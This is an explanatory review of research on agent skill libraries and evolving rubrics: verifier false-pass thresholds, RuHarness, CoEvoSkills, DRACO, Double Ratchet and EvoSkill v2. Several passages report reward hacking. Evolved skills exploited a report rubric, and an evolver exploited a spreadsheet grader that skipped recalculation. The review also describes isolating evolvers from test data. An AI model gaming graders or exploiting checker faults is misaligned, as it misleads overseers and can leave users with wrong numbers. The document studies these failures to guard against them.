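The following simplified example shows what verifier errors do to retirement by outcome. A skill truly succeeds in 30% of its uses, and the library retires skills whose observed success rate is below 50%. The verifier passes every successful run, but it also passes a share f of the failed ones. The observed success rate is then

0.3 + 0.7f.

This reaches 50% when f is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Above that false-pass rate, the library will keep the skill in the long run, because collecting more data makes the estimated pass rate more precise but doesn't remove the false passes from it.

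Symmetric errors behave differently. If the verifier reverses a share e of all verdicts, successes and failures alike, the observed rate is

0.3(1 − e) + 0.7e = 0.3 + 0.4e.

This stays below 50% as long as e is below 50%. The errors make the skill look better than it is, but never good enough to keep. It takes more runs to be sure.

| Verdicts on the skill | Observed success in the long run | Chance that it is below 50% after 10 uses | After 100 uses | After 1,000 uses |
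|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 30% | 85% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 40% of all verdicts reversed | 46% | 48% | 76% | 99% |
| 40% of failures passed | 58% | 20% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

The last two verifiers are both unreliable. Repeated testing eventually exposes the bad skill if the verifier's errors are symmetric. If the errors are false passes, the library is most likely to remove the skill early, when it happens to fail several checks in a row.

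In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in an agent that writes reports, a task with no reference answer, and checked the result on programming. They deliberately added errors to a deterministic success signal, so they knew which verdicts were wrong and could attribute changes in skill retirement to those errors. The design does not measure how biased any particular judge is.

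Bad skills were still retired when the noise in grading was symmetric. But once false passes exceeded a sharp threshold, retirement stopped working, and no amount of data could restore it, as in the example. Zhang and colleagues report that this happened across both kinds of task and at different failure rates. Only graders with almost no false passes, similar to a fixed verifier, avoided this failure.

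A threshold of 29% might suggest that most judges are safe, but the figure depends on the skill and the rule. If a skill truly succeeds at rate p and the library retires skills below rate t, the false-pass rate that protects it is

f = (t − p)/(1 − p).

*Library Drift*'s rule retires skills with a measured success rate of 45% or below. The skill that succeeds 30% of the time survives this rule if the grader passes more than about 21% of its failures. For a skill that succeeds 40% of the time, the threshold is only about 8%. Bad skills closer to the cut-off survive with fewer false passes, which may be why only nearly perfect graders avoided the problem in the experiments. Even symmetric errors can keep the 30% skill in the library under this stricter cut-off if they affect more than 37.5% of verdicts.

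| Retirement rule | False-pass rate above which a 30% skill stays | False-pass rate above which a skill that never works stays |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified example: success below 50% | 29% | 50% |
| *Library Drift*: success at or below 45% | 21% | 45% |
| *SkillMentor*: success below 5% | Stays even if every verdict is correct | 5% |

Real judges can be on either side of these thresholds. The judge in *EvoSpatial* (2026), a system for spatial reasoning, accepted 9% of the skill applications that people considered unsupported. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by Ahmed, Sahai and Leong, had 14 language models grade feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If a judge likewise passed more than 75% of failed agent runs, all three rules in the table would keep a skill that never worked.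 Grading feedback is a different task from grading agent runs, so this result only suggests how lenient a judge of agent runs could be.

### Why the score may not show it

In *The Blind Curator*, when a library stopped retiring bad skills, the agent's work became visibly worse only if the false passes also reduced the supply of new skills. Otherwise, the quality of the work held steady, and the failure to retire skills did not show up in any aggregate score.

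A judge that passes failed runs can keep an agent from writing new skills, because systems such as Ratchet write them in response to failures. Ratchet waits for at least three failures with a common pattern. If the judge passes those runs, the pattern never appears and the agent writes no skill to correct it.

The size limit can also hide the problem. A full library still removes its lowest-scoring skill whenever a new one arrives, so a developer who counts removals will see regular turnover. Zhang and colleagues therefore count these forced removals separately from retirements for poor performance.

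Forced removal can work fairly well even with a lenient judge. If every skill has the same false-pass rate, the observed scores rise and move closer together but stay in the same order, so the worst skill still scores lowest in the long run. This may help explain why quality held steady in some conditions, although a library that is not full would keep every skill.

False passes can change how skills rank by observed success rate if some skills receive more of them than others, as a skill that teaches the agent to satisfy the judge would. Suppose one skill truly succeeds 30% of the time but produces polished reports, and the judge passes 60% of its failures. A second skill truly succeeds 60% of the time, and the judge passes 10% of its failures. The first has an observed success rate of 72% and the second 64%, so a full library that removes the lower-ranked skill would discard the better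 one.

Because the final score can look good, Zhang and colleagues propose auditing the judge before the agent starts learning. The developer plants known defects in work and measures how often the judge passes it. For instance, if the judge passes 35 of 100 defective reports, its false-pass rate is about 35%, and the 30% skill in the simplified example would not be retired. The audit takes little work because nobody has to run the learning loop. But it tests only the kinds of defects the developer plants. A judge that reliably catches a missing section may still overlook a plausible figure that the agent invented.

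If a judge fails the audit, the developer can replace the judge or require stronger evidence for a pass. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) revise the evaluation metric along with the skills.

Most of the evidence for this account comes from one group of seven authors, from Amazon Web Services and HSBC, who wrote *Library Drift*, *The Blind Curator* and a separate paper on Ratchet (2026). The arithmetic behind the threshold does not depend on their experiments, but how often the threshold matters in working libraries is still an open question.

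### Correcting a skill instead of removing it

Retiring a skill discards all of it, even if only one part is wrong. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) corrects stored skills by attaching a testable contract to each one. The contract specifies when the skill applies and how to check from the agent's behavior whether it followed the skill, using criteria such as required steps, forbidden actions and a stopping condition.

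After each run, Skill-V compares the contract's verdict with the actual outcome. A contract that approves a failed run may be too permissive, and one that rejects a successful run may be too strict. In either case the system proposes a revision, while an ordinary failure can lead it to add a new skill.

Skill-V then tests the revised contract against stored runs. Compared with the previous version, the revision must not disagree with more outcomes, reject a larger share of successful runs, or have lower balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures). It must also preserve the skill's original purpose, so the system cannot remove a disagreement by changing what the skill is for.

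Skill-V had a success rate of 95.3% on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and 85.9% on WebShop, which simulates online shopping. Ma and colleagues report that its library stayed smaller than those of systems that mainly add skills. These success rates do not isolate the effect of the corrections, because Skill-V also adds skills, filters out skills that do not suit the task, and trains the agent's weights while the library changes.

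Skill-V needs reliable verdicts to correct a wrong skill, and false passes can lead it to spoil a correct one. The ALFWorld simulator can check whether the agent has put a clean cup on the table, but an office task may have only a lenient judge. Suppose a spreadsheet skill's contract correctly forbids counting subtotal rows, and the judge passes a run that counted them. Skill-V would treat the contract as too strict. Removing the rule would make the contract match the recorded outcomes more closely, so the revision could pass the test on stored runs.

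A run may involve several skills, so even when its outcome is judged accurately, success does not show which of them helped. Ma and colleagues use disagreements to choose what to examine, not as proof that a particular skill caused the result.

### Retiring skills a model no longer needs

A skill may also become unnecessary because a newer model can do the task without it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, call such a skill internalised and propose retiring it for that model only. A public skill collection serves many models, and a weaker model may still need the skill.

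A low paired gain does not identify these skills, because the gain is close to zero whether the model succeeds both with and without the skill or fails both times. Wang and colleagues call a skill uncovered when the model fails both times. An uncovered skill needs repair, or a different model that can use it. Retiring it would wrongly record that the model has mastered the task.

| Skill | Success without it | Success with it | Gain | Appropriate action |
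|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Low | High | High | Keep |
| Internalised | High | High | Near zero | Retire for this model |
| Uncovered | Low | Low | Near zero | Repair, or keep for other models |

Their rule therefore retires a skill if the score without it is at least 0.8. A high score might only mean that the test was too easy, so they accept it as evidence only if another model gains more than 0.1 from the skill on the same task. Nearly half of the high scores failed this check.

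Wang and colleagues tested 1,251 public skills on tasks written by a language model. A published rule that retires skills with a gain between −0.10 and 0.10 removed 57.5% of the uncovered skills for the main model. Their own rule removed none, but this is true by definition because uncovered skills have low scores without help. In a fairer comparison, which used one task to classify each skill and another to decide whether to retire it, the published rule removed 45% of the uncovered skills and their own rule removed 14%. The test is somewhat hard on the published rule, which originally averages over several tasks but had only one here.

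The verdicts are also noisy. When Wang and colleagues repeated the decision on a second task, agreement was 0.42 for their rule and 0.23 for the gain rule, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even with their rule, a single task is weak grounds for removing a skill. On SkillsBench, they detected no loss in performance from retiring the skills their rule flagged.

A lenient judge has opposite effects on this rule and on Ratchet. If the model meets 60% of a task's criteria without the skill and the judge wrongly passes half of the rest, the score is 80%, and the library retires a skill that the model still needs. This is a concern in the experiments because Qwen3.6-27B was both the main model under test and the judge of every run. The judge had explicit criteria, which should limit the problem.

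If an agent succeeds without a skill, that may not justify deleting the whole skill. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) argues that such success can show that the agent no longer needs procedural advice, but not that it can do without rules about permission and authority that the tests never exercised. A spreadsheet agent might add up totals perfectly without its checklist, so the developer could remove the instructions on adding. If the checklist also says to ask before changing the source records, the developer would have to test the agent on a task that changing them would make easier before removing that rule.

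## How are the criteria for judging agents revised as the agents change?

As an agent learns, it stops making some of the mistakes its criteria describe. Fixed criteria thus become less useful for finding the mistakes that remain. Some systems therefore alternate between revising the criteria and revising the agent, which researchers call co-evolution.

### Why fixed criteria lose value

Suppose a rubric for spreadsheet tasks includes the criterion "the agent recalculates the workbook before saving". At first, the agent does this in 60 of 100 runs, and most of the other 40 runs fail. The criterion separates good runs from bad ones and helps the developer find a fix. The developer adds the step to the agent's checklist, and the agent now recalculates in all 100 runs. If 25 of those runs still fail because the agent counts subtotal rows twice, they get the same mark on this criterion as the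 75 good ones.

Once every run satisfies 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria, every run scores at least 95%. Those 19 criteria still describe good work and would show whether the agent had returned to its old habits, but they no longer help a developer choose between two versions of a skill or decide what to repair next. Training also suffers, because many methods compare several attempts at the same task, and a criterion cannot distinguish between attempts that all satisfy it or all violate it.

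In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate nine simulated apps. One agent learned from a fixed rubric of 21 criteria. The percentage of criteria it met reached the mid-90s within about 25 of the 100 training steps and stayed there. After training, the agent still failed 19% of the ordinary test tasks and about 40% of the harder ones. These tasks were new to the agent, which may explain some of the failures.

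### How RuHarness finds new criteria

In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe RuHarness, a system that alternates between revising a rubric and revising the agent's harness. A single model with fixed weights runs the agent, writes the criteria, judges the runs and plans the changes.

In each round, the agent first attempts a set of practice tasks. The model then uses the verifier's output to write a report on each failed run. The report must quote the step where progress stopped and name a specific action the agent could have taken instead, rather than give advice such as "should have been more careful".

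The model proposes new criteria based on these reports, others on successful runs, and information about which failures the existing criteria missed and which criteria almost every run violates. A new criterion must describe something visible in a trajectory. It must also state what the agent does, not what it avoids, because an agent that did nothing would satisfy a prohibition.

A judge then reads the trajectories and marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. It does not see whether the run succeeded. If it did, it might mark failed runs down on every criterion, and even irrelevant ones would seem to predict failure.

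RuHarness checks new criteria before admitting them. It rejects a criterion if it does not apply in more than 80% of cases, if no failed run violates it, or if more than 90% of all runs and more than 90% of successful runs violate it. Criteria that pass enter a life cycle with four states. Some of the life cycle's rules use P, the failure rate among runs that violate the criterion minus the failure rate among all runs to which it applies.

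| State | Role | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | Newly admitted | Becomes active if P is above 0, or retired if no run violates it for four rounds |
| Active | Can guide changes to the harness | Becomes dormant if fewer than 5% of runs violate it for three rounds, or if it keeps applying to fewer runs. Retired if P stays below 0.10 for three rounds |
| Dormant | Monitored but not used | Becomes active again if at least 15% of runs violate it, or retired after four dormant rounds |
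| Retired | Permanently out of use | Nothing |

### Which criteria matter now

The active criteria compete for ten places on a priority list. RuHarness scores each one by its diagnostic utility:

U = D + 0.5C + P + 0.5N − 0.5Red.

A hypothetical criterion might be that the agent compares the department totals with the sum of the individual records before saving. Suppose half of the agent's 100 practice runs fail.

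| | Violated | Satisfied | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 failed runs | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 successful runs | 10 | 30 | 10 |

Suppose also that 5 of the failed runs violate this criterion and no other. The terms are then as follows.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| D, discrimination | How much more often failed runs violate the criterion than successful runs do, where it applies | 30/40 − 10/40 = 0.50 |
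| C, coverage | The share of all failed runs that violate it | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| P, predictive validity | How much more often runs fail when they violate it than when it merely applies | 30/40 − 40/80 = 0.25 |
| N, novelty | The share of failed runs that violate only this criterion | 5/50 = 0.10 |
| Red, redundancy | The largest overlap with another criterion: runs that violate both, divided by runs that violate either | Assumed to be 0.40 |

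The current harness has a utility of 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.90, and RuHarness recalculates this score every round.

A criterion can also score well by luck if only a few runs support it, so the ranking uses a more cautious estimate. RuHarness adds half a run to each of the six cells in the table of counts and draws 2,000 sets of proportions that are plausible given those counts. It recalculates D, C and P for each set, keeps N and Red fixed, and uses the utility that 80% of the draws exceed. For the invented criterion, this estimate is about 0.74. If the same proportions came from ten runs instead of 100, it would be only about 0.35, and a criterion with better evidence would probably take its place.

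### From criterion to harness change

The ten highest-ranked criteria go to a planning step, which proposes up to three changes to the harness. Each change can affect up to three components, such as the agent's instructions, its memory or its rules for when to stop. The plan must cite the trajectory steps it is based on, and a further check rejects plans that do not follow from the evidence.

The agent then tries the remaining candidates and the current harness on separate validation tasks. RuHarness adopts the best candidate only if it scores more than five percentage points above the current harness. The benchmark's own evaluator produces these scores. The rubric influences which changes the system tries but not how they are scored, so an agent that only learned to satisfy the rubric's criteria would gain nothing in validation.

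With only 26 validation tasks in software engineering, though, two extra successes are enough, so a useless change could pass by luck.

### The life of one criterion

The invented criterion about comparing totals easily passes the admission check, since it applies to 80 of the 100 runs and 30 failed runs violate it. Because P is 0.25, the criterion moves from probation to active in the same round and is added to the priority list. The planning step then produces a rule that the agent must compare the totals before finishing, and the rule passes the validation gate.

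In the next three rounds, fewer than 5% of runs skip the comparison, and the criterion becomes dormant. Another criterion takes its place on the list, perhaps one about leaving the source records unchanged. Later, a change to its memory makes the agent lose track of the records in long runs, and it skips the comparison in 18% of them. That is above the 15% threshold, so the criterion becomes active again. After another repair, the criterion goes dormant for four rounds and RuHarness retires it. If the problem came back, the system would need to propose a new criterion to catch it.

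The criterion could also have been retired while agents were still violating it. If the comparison stopped making a difference to success, P would fall, and the criterion would be retired after three rounds with P below 0.10.

This last rule may be too harsh on very hard tasks, because P can never exceed the success rate of the runs to which a criterion applies. GLM-4.7-Flash, one of the models Chen and colleagues tested, initially succeeded on 13% of the practice tasks in information retrieval. A criterion that applied to all of those runs could have a P of at most 0.13, even if the runs that satisfied it were exactly the ones that succeeded.

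Chen and colleagues found that on office tasks, fixing one weakness in the agent exposed a more specific one. In the first round, the main concern was whether the agent ran the scripts it had written. By round 3, it was whether the agent looked into the cause of an error, and by round 4, whether the required file existed under the right name. In round 8, a new rule required the agent to check that reference files existed before reading them.

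### What revising the rubric achieved

Chen and colleagues tested RuHarness on EvoAgentBench, which combines tasks from existing benchmarks in information retrieval, office work, software engineering, coding and mathematics. The averages below give each field equal weight. For each model, the best rival is the competing method with the highest held-out average, which is AHE for Qwen and Self-Harness for GLM.

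| Success rate (%) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, practice | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, held-out | GLM-4.7-Flash, practice | GLM-4.7-Flash, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.6 | 44.2 | 33.6 | 24.5 |
| Best rival | 60.1 | 49.2 | 40.6 | 32.7 |
| RuHarness | 62.4 | 53.7 | 43.3 | 38.0 |
| RuHarness without a rubric | 57.1 | 45.8 | – | – |
| RuHarness with its first rubric kept fixed | 56.5 | 44.4 | – | – |
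| RuHarness with the whole pool instead of the top ten | 59.1 | 49.0 | – | – |

With both models, RuHarness gained more on held-out tasks than on practice tasks (9.5 points versus 7.8 for Qwen), so the results show no sign of overfitting to the practice tasks. Its lead over the best other method is modest. With Qwen, RuHarness passed 181 of 337 held-out tasks and AHE passed 166. In each field, RuHarness passed at most three more tasks than the strongest other method in that field.

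Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for one field per model to see how much the results depended on chance. With Qwen, RuHarness averaged 50.0% on held-out office tasks and AHE 47.3%, a difference of just over one task in 50. RuHarness led more clearly on software tasks with GLM, averaging 51.9% against 45.4%.

A fixed rubric worked no better than no rubric and barely changed the held-out score. Chen and colleagues attribute this to outdated criteria, which kept directing changes at problems the agent had already solved. As evidence, they show that on office tasks the fixed criteria caught a shrinking share of the current failures, while the revised criteria continued to catch most of them.

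However, stale criteria don't fully explain the loss. The fixed rubric still helped in information retrieval, where it raised the held-out score from 20.0% to 29.2%. Much of the loss was in coding, where the held-out score fell from 65.1% to 57.0% and the practice score fell from 83.6% to 76.6%. Outdated criteria could lead the system to propose poor changes, but the validation gate should have stopped them. Every change the system adopted had first gained more than five points on the validation tasks, so luck on the 54 coding validation tasks may have let poor changes through. Chen and colleagues did not repeat this part of the experiment, so it is better evidence that revising a rubric helps than that a fixed rubric does harm.

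### Tests that get stricter

A system can also revise tests instead of a rubric. *EvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system, later renamed CoEvoSkills, that develops a separate skill for each SkillsBench task. A skill writer drafts the skill and uses it to attempt the task. A verifier, which is a second session of the same model, then writes its own tests from the task and the output files. It does not see the skill or the writer's reasoning, which makes it less likely to repeat the writer's mistakes.

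If the output fails a test, the verifier explains what went wrong and suggests a repair. The skill writer then revises the skill while the tests stay the same. Once the output passes all the tests, the system tries the skill in a fresh environment and runs the benchmark's hidden test. The skill writer learns only whether the skill passed. If it failed, the verifier's tests must have missed something, so the verifier writes stricter ones without knowing what the hidden test checks. The system can run the hidden test up to five times per task, and it keeps the version that scored best on that test.

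In one task, the agent has to work out a planet's orbital period from changes in a star's brightness.

| Round | Verifier's tests passed | Hidden checks passed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 15 | Not run | The skill had bugs |
| 2 | 15 of 15 | Not run | The agent had not completed a required progress checklist |
| 3 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 4 | The verifier's tests were too lenient |
| 4 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 4 | The stricter tests still missed a fault |
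| 5 | 19 of 22 | Not run | The verifier's tests failed the new version |
| 6 | 22 of 22 | 4 of 4 | The skill passed |

In round 3, the verifier accepted any period within 1% of its own estimate, but the hidden test required an exact match to five decimal places. By round 5, the verifier had become too strict. It calculated a period of 3.24158 days by a less accurate method and rejected the agent's better answer of 3.24156.

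CoEvoSkills makes its tests stricter when they pass work that the hidden test fails, but it has no rule for loosening them. If a test rejects correct work, the system keeps the test and revises the skill. A mistaken test could therefore push the skill writer away from a correct method before the hidden test can approve it.

### When the hidden test also gives the score

Claude Opus 4.6 passed 30.6% of SkillsBench tasks without skills, 53.5% with the benchmark's human-written skills, and 71.1% with skills from CoEvoSkills. When Zhang and colleagues removed the verifier from CoEvoSkills and let the skill writer learn only from the hidden test's pass-or-fail results, the pass rate fell to 41.1%.

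CoEvoSkills uses the benchmark's own verifier as its hidden test during development, and the same verifier produces the reported score on the same task. The 71.1% is therefore not a held-out score: although the skill writer never saw the hidden tests, the system used their results to decide when to write stricter tests and which version of the skill to keep.

During development, 75 of 85 tasks (88%) reached a perfect hidden score. Zhang and colleagues then ran the finished skills in five fresh evaluations and reported the average, 71.1%, so a skill that passed once by luck would not get full credit. They also gave the skills to six other models, whose scores rose by 35 to 44 points. But both tests used the tasks for which the skills had been developed, so they do not show whether a skill would help on another task of the same kind.

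Repeated access to the hidden test doesn't explain the whole gain, because the version without a verifier could also consult that test five times and did far worse. The experiments don't show how well CoEvoSkills would work with its verifier but no hidden test. That comparison is the most relevant to real work, because a user who already had a reliable hidden test would have less need for a second verifier.

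It is also unclear how much the skill writer learned from the hidden test. According to the description of the method, it received only pass or fail. But Zhang and colleagues attribute the successful change of method in the planet task to repeated feedback of "75%", which would have shown the skill writer how close it was to passing.

CoEvoSkills also had help from background documents. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which compares CoEvoSkills with other methods, reports that the published system comes with one for each task. Zhang and colleagues wrote these documents, which are not part of SkillsBench. Both the skill writer and the verifier read them during development, but the agent does not have them in the final evaluation. The skill writer's instructions require it to put every rule from such documents into the skill.

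An agent that read the background material before attempting the task passed 42.4%, which is 11.8 points more than without it and slightly more than the version of CoEvoSkills without a verifier. These two results, each from a single run, suggest that pass or fail verdicts added little on their own and that the verifier's detailed explanations were important. The 40.5-point gain, however, reflects both co-evolution and information the unaided agent never had.

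### New criteria at every training step

RuHarness and CoEvoSkills both use true outcomes during learning, but DRACO, Gandhi and colleagues' method, trains an agent's weights without them. The agent attempts each training task six times. A judging model, GPT-5.4, first writes criteria from the task's instructions, then reads the attempts and adds criteria for the subgoals and mistakes it finds. It merges duplicates, scores the attempts, and drops every criterion that no attempt failed.

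If an attempt passes p of the remaining criteria and fails f, ignoring those that don't apply to it, its reward is

R = (p − f)/(p + f).

An attempt that passes six criteria and fails two gets a reward of 0.5. The judge also identifies the steps responsible for each verdict. DRACO uses this to reinforce the steps with good verdicts most strongly when an attempt is better than average, and to discourage the steps with bad verdicts most strongly when it is worse than average.

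Training measures how many standard deviations each attempt's reward is from its group's average. When every criterion applies to every attempt, dropping one that all six pass changes the rewards but not these distances, so useful new information has to come from the criteria that the judge adds. DRACO also keeps criteria that all six attempts fail, which don't help rank the attempts either.

Most of the criteria it adds are very specific. Gandhi and colleagues counted 6,245 distinct criteria during training, of which 84.4% applied to only one task. For a task that involved following the artists in a user's playlists, one criterion was whether the agent removed duplicate artists first. Attempts failed 26.7% of applicable checks under the new criteria, compared with 5.5% under the fixed rubric, so the new criteria gave more opportunity to distinguish between attempts.

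The table shows how the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did on AppWorld's test tasks after training with different rewards.

| Training reward | Ordinary tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.4% | 49.7% |
| AppWorld's own tests | 80.0% | 59.9% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 60.5% |
| Fixed rubric, credit by step | 81.9% | 59.4% |
| New criteria | 82.1% | 59.3% |
| New criteria, credit by step (DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% |

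DRACO scored highest on both sets, and it beat training on AppWorld's own tests without access to their results. New criteria alone raised the score by only 1.0 point on ordinary tasks and lowered it by 1.2 points on harder ones. The fixed rubric stopped distinguishing between most attempts a quarter of the way through training, yet the agent trained with it did about as well as the one trained with new criteria alone. This may be because the few remaining failures still provided some signal, since training magnifies small differences within a group.

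New criteria helped more when credit was assigned to individual steps, adding 3.4 points on ordinary tasks and 2.1 on harder ones. This makes sense because a criterion about duplicate artists applies to particular steps, while a general criterion may not. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between training runs, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

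Revising criteria also requires a capable judge. Gandhi and colleagues repeated the judge's work with the trained Qwen model in place of GPT-5.4. Qwen agreed with GPT-5.4 on 89.4% of verdicts, but it passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed and became more lenient as training went on. It had particular trouble leaving criteria out. When merging proposals, it kept an average of 15.3 criteria per task, compared with 6.3 for GPT-5.4, and a smaller share of its criteria caught a failure in at least one attempt.

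### What sets off a revision

The three systems respond to different events, and they change different parts of the agent.

| | RuHarness | CoEvoSkills | DRACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers new criteria | Failures in each round of practice | A skill that passes the verifier's tests but fails the hidden test | Each new group of attempts at a task |
| What changes in the evaluation | A shared pool of criteria and their priorities | The tests for one task | The criteria for one task |
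| What changes in the agent | The harness | The skill | The model's weights |
| Use of true outcomes while learning | To diagnose failures, rank criteria and accept changes | Up to five hidden verdicts per task | None |
| Tasks behind the reported score | Held-out | The same tasks | Held-out |

RuHarness is the only one of the three that keeps a record of old criteria, so it can restore one when an old mistake returns. DRACO creates new criteria for each group of attempts, so the judge can respond to a mistake only after it appears in one of those attempts. CoEvoSkills keeps its tests but revises them only when they prove too lenient.

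The systems also need different amounts of outside information. RuHarness needs a record of which practice runs failed, so it suits tasks that already have a good verifier. Like Ratchet, it cannot respond to failures that the verifier misses. CoEvoSkills needs a true verdict only when a skill has passed its own tests. DRACO needs no such verdict, so it can be used where no verifier exists. But if its judge writes a criterion that rewards the wrong behaviour, nothing in the training process can expose the mistake, so such a system needs other safeguards to keep its criteria tied to the task.

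## What keeps revised criteria tied to the task?

Anyone who can change the criteria can raise the score by making them easier. Suppose an agent meets 15 of the 20 equally weighted criteria in a spreadsheet rubric and scores 75%. Deleting four of the criteria it fails raises the score to 94% without improving the workbooks. This can happen even when nobody intends to cheat, because a system that drafts ten versions of a rubric and keeps the one that scores its current agent highest will tend to keep a lenient one. *DecoEvo*, which describes a system for revising an agent's skills and its rubrics together, warns that apparent progress can come from this kind of selection.

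Fixed criteria avoid this problem but have others. An agent can learn shortcuts that satisfy them, and they give no information about qualities they leave out. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) note in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that search methods for self-improving agents generally assume a fixed test. The University of Cambridge's article on their work, *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), compares such a test to a ceiling. Iacob and colleagues' system instead makes the evaluation harder as the agent improves. A harder test is useful only if it still tests the task, so something the learning process cannot change has to keep it tied to the task.

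### A metric tied to ten reference items

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang and colleagues present Double Ratchet, a system for tasks without a reliable verifier. One loop revises the agent's skills, and another revises the metric that scores its work. The metric is a set of small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of defect. For spreadsheets, one might flag empty totals and another might flag totals that the agent typed in as fixed numbers. A developer can read the detectors to see why a workbook lost marks.

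The metric loop searches for a combination of detectors that agrees with a reference set of ten items. It also takes account of the consensus on unlabelled outputs. Zhang and colleagues then audit the result against a separate reference set that the loop never reads.

The audit matters because a search can find a detector that matches all ten items by luck. A detector that passed or failed work at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. A search that tried 1,000 such detectors would have a 62% chance of finding at least one that did. On new reference items, that detector would be right only half the time, and a large enough held-out set would show this.

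Zhang and colleagues tested the evolved metric by comparing two versions of the same skill loop. One used the evolved metric, and the other used the true outcomes or, where none existed, the best available rubric. The tasks were short Python programs, queries to company databases, and reports with no reference answer. On held-out tasks, the evolved metric produced 88 to 110% of the other version's gain. For example, if the other version had raised success by 20 points, the evolved metric would have raised it by 17.6 to 22 points.

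Chance differences between runs could produce a figure above 100%, so such a figure does not mean that the evolved metric was better than the truth. For reports, the standard of comparison was only a rubric, and matching the gain from a rubric is weaker evidence than matching the gain from true outcomes.

### How the metric became empty

When Zhang and colleagues removed the guards that tied the metric to its reference items, the metric collapsed into a detector that carries no information about quality. It did not collapse when they removed the life cycle that manages the detectors.

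Consensus alone does little to keep revised criteria tied to the task, because detectors that pass every workbook agree perfectly. If three of the ten reference items contain known defects, a metric that passes everything gets those three wrong, which pushes the search toward detectors that find defects.

A metric that passes everything would also be easy for the skill loop to satisfy. Its false-pass rate would be 100%, and *The Blind Curator*, by the same group, found that libraries stop retiring bad skills once that rate passes a much lower threshold.

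### How skills gamed the report rubric

The reference items did not prevent every exploit. In the report-writing experiment, the evolved skills exploited the rubric, and an independent judge caught it. Adding a single detector fixed the problem. For example, a hypothetical rubric that rewards reports for including numbers might favour a skill that puts one in every paragraph. A detector for unsourced numbers would remove that advantage.

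After the repair, a judge that took the task into account compared reports written with the evolved skills to reports from before the skills evolved, and preferred the newer reports in 77% of decided pairs. This is a relative measure, so both reports in a pair could be poor. It also excludes undecided pairs. If the judge had left half of all pairs undecided, the newer reports would have won 38.5% of the total and lost 11.5%.

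The judge could catch the exploit because the skills had not adapted to its verdicts. If developers repair the metric every time the judge flags a problem, the skills will gradually adapt to the judge too, just as a validation set in effect becomes a training set with repeated use. After many repairs, developers would need a new judge or a sample of reports graded by people.

### The agent that sets the tasks must not write the skills

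If the agent that writes the skills can choose the tasks, it could also raise the score without changing the criteria. It could drop the test tasks that the skills fail, or read the test answers while writing the skills. *EvoSkill v2* points out that such a run would look just like a successful one.

The system it describes divides the work among three agents. A benchmark adaptor turns the user's description of a benchmark into a list of tasks, assigns each one to practice, validation or testing, and prepares a folder of material about the practice tasks. A solver attempts the tasks, and an evolver reads the practice attempts and rewrites the skills. The user supplies the grader, and the task list cannot change after the evolver starts.

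The evolver runs on a machine that never receives the validation or test attempts or their scores. This barrier holds even if the evolver tries to get around it, whereas an instruction not to look would work only if the evolver obeyed it. The developers also checked the adaptor's folder by hand for material that the evolver should not see. The adaptor and the evolver can read and change different things, but they normally use the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so they may share blind spots.

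Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* describes a similar rule in a commercial product. A separate evaluation service scores each proposed fix to an agent, and whatever proposed the fix never grades it.

However, isolation cannot protect against a faulty grader. An earlier version of EvoSkill found a fault in the grader for SpreadsheetBench v2, where agents edit real workbooks. The grader compared the values stored beside the formulas with a reference workbook, without recalculating them first. The evolver exploited this with a skill that had the solver correct formulas as text but avoid recalculating the workbook. This is the opposite of the spreadsheet checklist's advice, and it could leave a user with numbers that do not match their formulas.

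The grader in EvoSkill v2 recalculates every formula. The developers found that some reference workbooks contained saved values that differed from freshly calculated ones. They removed the affected tasks and other unusable ones, leaving 218 of 297. An evolver that removed tasks would be cheating, but the developers did so before there were any skills whose scores could benefit.

They then compared EvoSkill v2 with SkillOpt and SkillBoost. The solver attempted 104 held-out tasks three times each, for a total of 312 attempts.

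| Skills used | Passes when the optimiser saw detailed feedback | Passes when it saw only pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 81 |
| SkillBoost | 101 | 85 |
| SkillOpt | 102 | 107 |
| EvoSkill v2 | 126 | 105 |

With detailed feedback, EvoSkill v2's evolver could read the complete expected workbooks for the practice tasks, while SkillOpt saw the wrong cells in each failed attempt and SkillBoost saw only one of them. When every system learned only whether an attempt had passed, EvoSkill v2 did not outperform SkillOpt. The table suggests that an evolver can benefit a great deal from the answers to practice tasks, provided it has no access to the test. It does not measure the value of the separation, because the evolver could not alter the tasks in any of the versions compared.

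Separation does not prevent overfitting either. In the SpreadsheetBench v2 run, the practice score rose far more than the validation score. EvoSkill v2 at least avoids overfitting to its validation tasks through repeated selection, because it accepts the skills from every round instead of using validation scores to choose among them.

### A rubric learned from labelled runs

Developers can use runs with known outcomes to write the rubric. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called RubricForge. A model reads the judge's verdicts on these runs and revises the rubric to bring the verdicts closer to the true outcomes. The system uses separate validation runs to choose a version of the rubric, then freezes it. After that, the judge grades each new run in a single call, without checking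 the result in the environment.

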